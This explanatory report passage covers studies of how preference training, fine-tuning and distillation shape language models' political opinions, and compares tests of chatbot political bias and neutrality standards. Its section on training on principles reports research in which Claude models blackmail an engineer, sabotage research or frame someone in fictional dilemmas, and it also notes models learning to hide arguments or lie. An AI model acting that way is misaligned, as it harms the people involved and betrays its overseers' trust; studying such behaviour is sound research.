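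With UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 11 points under PPO, 2 under DPO and 18 under SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of such training as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no share moved by more than 13 points, but less so for climate action, where support rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets hardly differ in values. They measured the stance of both answers in each pair, and in most pairs the difference was small. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers to the car question support the ban and one is better written, the model learns only about writing from the comparison. This fits Obi and colleagues' finding that preferred and rejected texts in hh-rlhf mention almost the same values.

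To test the explanation, Bhatia's team built a dataset in which the answers did differ. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one under an instruction to support a value and the other under an instruction to oppose it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer counted as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer did. The smaller Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, changed as follows on immigration:

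| Algorithm | Rise in supporting answers when training preferred support | Rise in opposing answers when training preferred opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | 8 points |
| DPO | 53 points | 46 points |
| SimPO | 15 points | 2 points |

DPO can therefore change a stance a great deal when the data contrast the two sides. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the model already tends to take but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. The smaller Qwen model fits this description, with a rise of 56 points in one direction and 16 in the other. The Llama model does not fit it on abortion, where supporting answers rose by 84 points and opposing answers rose by 90, from almost never to nearly every time.

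PPO's small effect probably has several causes. One is the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. When the researchers reduced this penalty, they found larger shifts. Another may be that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. If a model fine-tuned on WildChat seldom opposes immigration, the reward model has few opposing answers to reward.

PPO also had much larger effects on models fine-tuned on Alpaca, which take sides more often. When they were trained to favor opposing answers, such answers on immigration rose by 37 points, more than under DPO. The appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models in this setting, so one set is probably a copying error, but at least one model changed a lot under PPO.

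The comparison between algorithms can't show that DPO itself is better at changing opinions, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers took these settings from common practice, so the results may still be a fair guide to the effect of each algorithm as developers normally use it.

### Mixing the opinions of two groups

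Real training data rarely contain only one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the proportions of the two sides. Using OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions, they compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

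The researchers used half the questions for training, each in 25 wordings. For every pair of groups, they made 11 versions of the training data, in which the first group's answer was the right one in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and the second group's answer was right in the rest.

Liu and colleagues trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2). Every training run began with supervised fine-tuning. Some runs stopped there, and others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Liu and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt and rewarded those that matched one group's answer, picking the group at random in proportion to its share of the mixture. By default, they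 used evenly mixed data for every stage but the last.

The agreement score measures which group a trained model resembles:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

It leaves out answers that match neither group. The amplification score is agreement − p when p, the first group's share of the training data, is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

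Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. On 100 test questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 86 times, the Republican answer 12 times and some other answer twice. Agreement excludes the two other answers, so it is 86/98, or about 0.88. Amplification is 0.88 − 0.70, or 18 percentage points. An amplification of zero would mean the model had reproduced the training mixture exactly.

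Averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups, amplification was as follows:

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15 points | −5 points |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 points | −7 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 points | −8 points |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 points | −10 points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 points | −9 points |

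On questions covered in training, the models amplified the majority group's opinions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training sequence. The exception was Qwen on education, after GRPO and then DPO. The models also amplified the majority's opinions when the researchers diluted the opinion data with ordinary task data. On questions outside the training data, the models moved towards the majority group, but usually by less than the training mixture would imply.

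Some of this amplification comes from the score, which counts only the model's most probable answer. If fine-tuning reproduced a 70:30 mixture perfectly, the model would give the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, so agreement would be 1. Yet 30% of users would receive the Republican answer if the model sampled its answers from these probabilities. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification on the covered questions shrank for every sequence, most of all for fine-tuning alone, but it did not disappear.

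The full probabilities also matter when the data are evenly mixed, because models that behave differently can all have an agreement score near 0.5. After fine-tuning alone, a model trained on such data was close to undecided on each question. After fine-tuning, DPO and then GRPO, it was nearly certain of each answer, with about half its answers on each side. If the questions had included the car ban, the model with only fine-tuning would have given different users different answers, while the model with all three stages would have given nearly everyone the same one.

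In another test, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. For fine-tuning and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning that led to the answer each example required. Models trained this way followed the mixture closely, so a 70:30 mixture gave an agreement score of roughly 0.7. Reasoning therefore removed most of the amplification, but the models still favoured whichever group supplied more of the answers. Many current chatbots reason before they reply, but their developers don't usually train them on reasoning written to justify a randomly assigned opinion, so the result may not apply to them.

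These experiments also gave the models no way to be neutral. A model had to pick one of two to five options on a question chosen because two groups disagreed about it. A chatbot asked about the car ban can set out both sides, but Liu and colleagues' scores don't measure how often it would.

### Removing a lean

A developer that finds a political lean in its model may try to train it away. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, producing agreement scores that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy further to find the mixture that would bring its score back to 0.5.

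A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked for all 11 copies, and each needed a mixture that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, evenly mixed comparisons left each model near its starting lean, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of comparisons in favour of the other side.

The formula for the optimum in preference training explains why. Suppose a model supports the car ban in 90% of its answers and the developer wants an even split. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of answers for and against the ban pulls the model towards 50%, because the model learns to imitate the examples. But in preference training, if each side wins half the comparisons, the reward gap is zero and the formula leaves the model at 90%. To reach 50% at s = 3, the answer against the ban would have to win about 68% of the comparisons.

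Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, no mixture could restore balance for 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 of the Qwen copies and 8 of the OLMo copies. When DPO came last, the same was true of 3 Llama copies, 7 Qwen copies and no OLMo copies. The lean may have been harder to remove partly because the researchers had already trained it in twice, using the original mixture in both earlier stages.

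A political lean that later training has reversed can also come back. In one test, the researchers took models that had first learned to give Republican answers and then, in a second stage, Democratic ones. Undoing half of the second stage's change to the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) flipped 59% of the Democratic answers back to Republican ones. The same step flipped only 1% in models that had favoured Democratic answers from the start. Models that give the same answers can therefore respond very differently to further changes.

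### Passing a lean to another model

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's opinions pass to its student when the training data contain no opinion questions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings, such as one that favoured Democratic answers and one that favoured Republican ones. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of academic knowledge or a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on these answers and then asked them opinion questions.

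Students of Democratic-leaning teachers gave more Democratic answers than students of Republican-leaning teachers, and the same pattern held for education and religion. It appeared with all three sets of questions and all three student models, though it was weakest in Qwen. Some questions in the academic test may touch on politics, but arithmetic problems do not, so the students trained on arithmetic must have picked up the lean from something else in the teachers' answers, which the experiment does not identify.

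Other models now write most of the example answers used in fine-tuning, so a developer could remove every political question from those examples and still copy some of the politics of the model that wrote them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that removing fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it studied in its Gemini models include negative emotion, confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in contrived tests.

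### Does RLHF give chatbots their politics?

Preference training can give a model its politics, as people often say of RLHF, but this depends on which answers are compared. The two studies agree on this more than their main results suggest. Liu and colleagues paired the two groups' answers in every DPO comparison, as Bhatia and colleagues did in their synthetic dataset, and in both cases DPO substantially changed the models' opinions. In the public preference datasets, most pairs contained no such contrast, and the models mostly kept the stance they had learned in fine-tuning.

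Evidence from much larger models also points to fine-tuning, although it concerns safety rather than politics. Google DeepMind applied supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models behaved much like the finished products on tests of how they handled ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other model families.

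Even when a model picks up opinions through fine-tuning, RLHF may still be their source, because the example answers may come from a model that has already been through it. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When a Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat learns to decline questions about immigration, the habit may have started with the raters and instructions behind GPT-3.5. The experiments measure the effect of the last dataset, but they can't show where the people or models that wrote it got their views.

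Preferred and rejected answers in commercial preference data may also differ more in the opinions they express than those in the public datasets. xAI's tutors had instructions to look for "woke ideology", and Anthropic rewards Claude for not taking partisan stances. Both practices distinguish answers by their politics, so in these cases preference training or reinforcement learning may shape opinions more than Bhatia and colleagues found with UltraFeedback and hh-rlhf. The companies do not publish the data needed to check this.

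The two studies of opinion used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may generalise differently from the same examples. Neither study tested how much of a model's lean comes from pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues left that question for later work, and Liu and colleagues could not measure opinions in their base models, which picked the first option on at least 95% of the questions.

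### Training on reasons and principles

The training data in the studies of Bhatia and Liu contain answers to contested questions. Developers also train models on general principles, hoping the models will judge well in situations that nobody listed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured the model's conduct, rather than its opinions on contested questions, in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

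Without further training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples:

| Examples | Approximate size (tokens) | Unethical choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
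| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour helped only a little, but adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. The advice examples matched the result of the largest set with a small fraction of the text, even though the model in them gives advice rather than acting itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misconduct.

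To produce the advice, Claude wrote an answer, reread the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the model chose the unethical option 19% of the time, nearly as often as with no extra training. The values in the answers therefore mattered more than the subject of the examples, and those values came from the constitution as Claude interpreted it.

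A second experiment used documents instead of conversations. Before the usual fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on generated texts about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They suspect that without such training, models behave like the AIs described in their pretraining text, including science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the dilemmas when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

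The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which is consistent with the finding that later training stages tend to preserve the effects of earlier ones. But the model did not fully adopt the content of the documents. It answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think", which suggests that part of what it had learned was facts about a character called Claude.

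These results don't show that training on principles would change a model's position on immigration or abortion. Almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the training had a clear target, which it wouldn't have on a contested question. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, on its own models.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, has since written in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

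Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for opinions in their experiments, with a much weaker lean on questions that the training data did not cover. A model that has learned to stay neutral on abortion and gun control may therefore still take a side on a local dispute such as the car ban.

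## Tests of the opinions finished models express

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on different data, so most research on commercial chatbots tests their answers instead. These tests show what a chatbot says by default. Researchers can use them to trace an opinion to its source only by comparing two versions of a model that differ in a known way, such as before and after training on human feedback.

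### Questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a model a survey written for people. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues created OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions that later studies of reward models and training reused. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the 0-to-1 match score that Elle later applied to reward models.

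Four of the models were base models, and the companies had tuned the other five to follow human preferences. Here are the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and its most recent tuned model at the time, text-davinci-003:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
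| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, but the drop for liberals was only about half the drop for the very conservative. Much of the general drop comes from the tuned model's certainty. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, including approval of President Biden, while real groups were divided. Strong optimisation would produce this certainty from a modest majority. The base model spread its probabilities more widely, which helps to explain why it matched all the groups about equally well.

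OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. Santurkar and colleagues note that this group resembles InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young graduates. Almost none of those raters were over 65, an age group that all the models matched poorly. But the researchers warn against concluding that the raters' opinions caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data or named the raters behind its commercial models. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar mentions the companies' own opinions as another possible source. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always have the effect it had at OpenAI.

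A forced choice may not predict what a model writes when it can answer freely. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models had used prompts that pushed the model to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues left out this push, four of their ten models never picked one. In a sample of the answers that did not fit the format, 63% argued both sides and 95% said the model couldn't express an opinion.

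Small changes in wording also affected the result. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" each statement, moved its position on the political chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

The researchers then had two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. A model from the French company Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing in multiple choice to agreeing in free text, so the format seems to affect how readily a model agrees.

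One point in favour of questionnaires is that both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording of the multiple-choice prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the quiz by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on many different questionnaires. A quiz may therefore be a fair guide to a model's general direction but a poor guide to any one answer. Quizzes can also track change, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots quizzed, only Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington politics.

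### Free answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, tested longer answers by asking 24 models 30 political questions. They had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model had written each one, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

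On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this lean, though Democrats saw it less strongly. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the perceived lean was strongest for OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's. Ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

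One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba recommended abolition, arguing that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and better. The models could therefore already write balanced answers, and their lean was partly a default that a sentence in the prompt could change. The researchers told Fox Business that they wanted to measure how users see the models, not to judge companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

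The Washington Post modelled a test of six newer chatbots on this study in June 2026. It sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
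| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

These percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions. If the list was that long, a single answer changes a model's score by more than three points. One answer could therefore account for the gap between Claude and Grok, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be explained that way.

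Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. A developer's stated values evidently do not always outweigh what a model has learned elsewhere. But Grok's position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's, and The Decoder suspects that xAI intervened on that topic.

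### Writing tasks

People often ask a chatbot to write something rather than to give its opinion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested such requests before Sweden's September 2026 election in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined 107 policy proposals, 97 from online voting guides and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks from *IssueBench* (2025), a set of prompts based on real requests to chatbots. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, and the researchers requested 148,302 Swedish texts from six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal.

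Given neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 of the 107, and DeepSeek did so for 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal.

The prompts probably explain much of this support. One "neutral" prompt is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that follows it has to argue in favour. The models other than Grok also tended to support conflicting proposals. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, though few people would want both.

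A habit of agreeing can't explain Grok's answers, because the model took the conservative position in both cases, opposing the third gender (−0.46) and strongly supporting the repeal (+1.92). It also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged close to zero. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's answers with Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views. That fits what journalists have found in xAI's instructions, but the test measures only what Grok wrote. Grok's answers also varied on the same issue. Of its 77 texts on the third gender, 12 were in favour, 25 were neutral, 37 were against and three were refusals.

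The researchers also measured each model's average distance from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were the closest party to each of the six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The measure also favours parties with milder answers. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that is neutral on everything is 1 point from a party that always answers mildly and 2 points from one that always answers strongly. For the mostly neutral OpenAI model, the ranking may reflect how strongly each party answered as much as which side it took.

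### The language of the prompt

A model may also take different positions in different languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. They asked each model, in each language, for ten passages in favour of a position on each topic, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple classifier learned to separate the passages for and against. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two.

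Model, language and topic together explained only 12% of the variation. The other 88% was among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, each from a different prompt. Language accounted for 62% of the explained variation, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model for 12% of it, or between 1% and 2% of the total. The effect of language depended on the topic, so no language was more conservative across all topics. These results support Röttger and colleagues' advice to make claims only about the setting tested.

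The pattern across languages was similar in models from nine developers, so it probably does not come from one company's raters or rulebook. It may come from training text that the models share, or from the prompts, because every model received the same translated phrases and the researchers could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation's wording.

### Companies' own tests

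OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. In each, a language model does the scoring.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. On immigration, one asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another says that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking scores each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, and looks for five faults:

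- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user has not asked for one side
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models. The earlier scores were already low (0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o in what OpenAI calls the worst case), so a 30% reduction is only a few hundredths. The models showed bias more often when prompts were charged, and charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. Biased answers usually expressed an opinion, covered one side more than the other, or amplified the user's stance.

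OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political perspectives. For the car ban, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour and the other for an essay against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two responses together and checks whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and also measures how often responses acknowledge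 opposing views and how often the model refuses:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which asks for even-handedness, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so Claude's scores for even-handedness don't separate the effect of its training from the effect of the prompt.

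### Can a model grade political bias?

A grader with a political lean may rate answers that share it as balanced. Anthropic's first reply is that other graders mostly agree with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Claude also ranked two competitors' models above its own, so it was not simply favouring itself.

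Agreement between models is only limited evidence that their grades are right, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. When the graders disagreed, it was partly because they applied different standards of even treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in its appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side's case was clearly more persuasive, while Claude failed those pairs. Neither grader made an obvious mistake in these cases.

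Models are more dependable when they only have to say which side a text takes. Röttger and colleagues had people label 200 open-ended answers, and GPT-4's labels were 99% to 100% accurate compared with theirs. Deciding whether two essays are equally persuasive is harder, and people also disagree about it. In the Swedish study, the researchers published their results before people had finished checking Gemini's labels.

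Using several graders can at least show which findings depend on the choice of grader. Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's method to their own texts with graders from three developers. The share of pairs that passed ranged from 86% to 97%, but the failures were concentrated on the same topics with all three graders. With the grader the researchers chose, these topics were gender, immigration and climate change.

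### Tests in real accounts

Most tests send each question to a model with no information about the user. ChatGPT can use its memory of earlier conversations, so two people who ask it the same question may get different answers. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test, run in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, with 160 Americans living in states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Neither was given the memory setting.

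ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers first measured how much two answers to the same question differed with memory off. Answers with memory on differed from those with memory off by 0.12 standard deviations more than this, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

The effect is small, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point. It came from what the answers emphasised rather than from open advice. Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright. Princeton CITP describes the results as preliminary.

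This test isolates a source of slant more clearly than the others, because the same person asked the same question with only the memory setting changed. The extra slant towards the user's party must come from what ChatGPT remembered, although training probably determines how it uses that information. The comparison can't detect any lean that ChatGPT shows to all users whether memory is on or off.

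### Why the tests disagree

Results for the same company's models can differ widely between tests. Americans in the 2025 study saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, but Anthropic's test gave xAI's Grok 4 a near-perfect score. In 2026 the Post found that 40% of Grok 4.3's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, while the Swedish researchers found the same model to the right of its competitors on migration, crime and gender. OpenAI's models were the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one.

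Some of this reflects different versions, countries and languages. But the tests also use different standards of neutrality, and a chatbot can meet one standard while failing another:

| Standard | Example | What a chatbot that meets it might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Even treatment of opposing requests | Anthropic's paired prompts | Write equally good essays for and against the car ban, but support the ban whenever a user asks what the city should do |
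| Balance within one answer | The Post's test | Give both sides on a question that evidence has settled |
| Closeness to public opinion | OpinionQA | Support the ban in 60% of conversations, because 60% of people do, and never mention the other side |
| Users' perceptions | The Stanford and Dartmouth study | Seem fair to people who share a false belief |

Claude's results illustrate the first two standards. Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, but only 46% of its responses acknowledged opposing views. The two results are compatible because many of the prompts asked it to argue for one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares tone as well as helpfulness in responses to paired requests, checking whether a model writes about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, with similar sentiment.

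Closeness to public opinion is the hardest of these standards to defend as an ideal. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to treat OpinionQA as a target, because a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also match the public's prejudices.

Most of the tests also place every issue on a line from left to right. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) conclude from their audit that one axis is not enough. People's opinions do not fit neatly on a single axis either. In a survey of more than 7,000 Americans, described below, views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative divide.

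*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and that they can do so in a single output, across everything one system writes, or across all the AI systems people use. The Post's method tests neutrality in single outputs, while paired prompts test it across one system's outputs. Hall suggests an approach at the level of all systems, in which companies could offer models with different politics, but he worries that people would then hear only what they already believe.

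### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a chatbot should answer a controversial question in a way that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from both sides.

He rejects the simpler goal of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train for that by penalising any change in users' voting intentions, but the chatbot would then learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people's opinions from changing.

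Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define the idea more precisely. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. First, discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. Then choose the one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. Here is an invented example:

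| Answer on the car ban | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the ban | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Opposes the ban | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Gives each side's best case | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Says only that the issue is complicated | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The vague answer has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, which gives each side's best case. The rule therefore discards the vague answer and selects the balanced one.

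The researchers tested the standard on 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some charged. Five models answered each prompt in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. The researchers then asked 7,434 people for their positions on four issues and had them rate one answer on each issue, without telling them which model had written it.

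| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 60% of issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. On average, each side rated it only 0.06 lower than an answer arguing that side's case. Grok's default answers also got almost equal approval from the two sides, but there was usually another answer that both sides preferred, so these answers were on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of issues.

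On some issues, balanced answers lowered approval much more. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues criticise companies' tests for being proprietary and for not using human evaluations. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which has published its prompts and grading instructions. The second is stronger, because people's approval is direct evidence of whether they find an answer fair, and a model's grade is only a substitute for it. But Stray and colleagues compared only eight types of answer, so a better type than the one they found best may exist.

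### When one side is wrong about the facts

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values. They asked about carbon taxes, for example, and not about whether the climate is changing. Suppose someone applied their rule to the question of whether childhood vaccines cause autism, which large studies have answered in the negative. The approval scores here are invented:

| Answer | People who accept the evidence | People who believe vaccines cause autism | Gap |
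|---|---|---|---|
| Says no in one sentence | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Says no, then explains the studies and why people worried | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Says experts are divided and gives both sides | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

All three answers are on the Pareto frontier, so the rule chooses the third, which is false.

Stray and colleagues expect their standard to encourage accuracy, because each side can mark down the other's falsehoods. Whether that is enough depends on how harshly people do so and on how the rule measures balance. If the rule uses the gap between the two sides' approval, the second answer wins only if approval of the false one among people who accept the evidence falls from 0.50 to below 0.10. The researchers also consider choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less. The second answer would then win once the same group's approval of the false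 one fell below 0.40. The two measures gave similar results in the researchers' own data on values.

The survey's wording might also help. Stray originally asked whether an answer fairly includes a person's perspective, not whether the person approves of the answer. Someone who distrusts vaccines could say that the second answer describes their worry fairly and still disagree with its conclusion. But participants in the 2026 study gave closely related ratings for approval, fairness, bias and inclusion, which suggests that many people do not separate these judgements.

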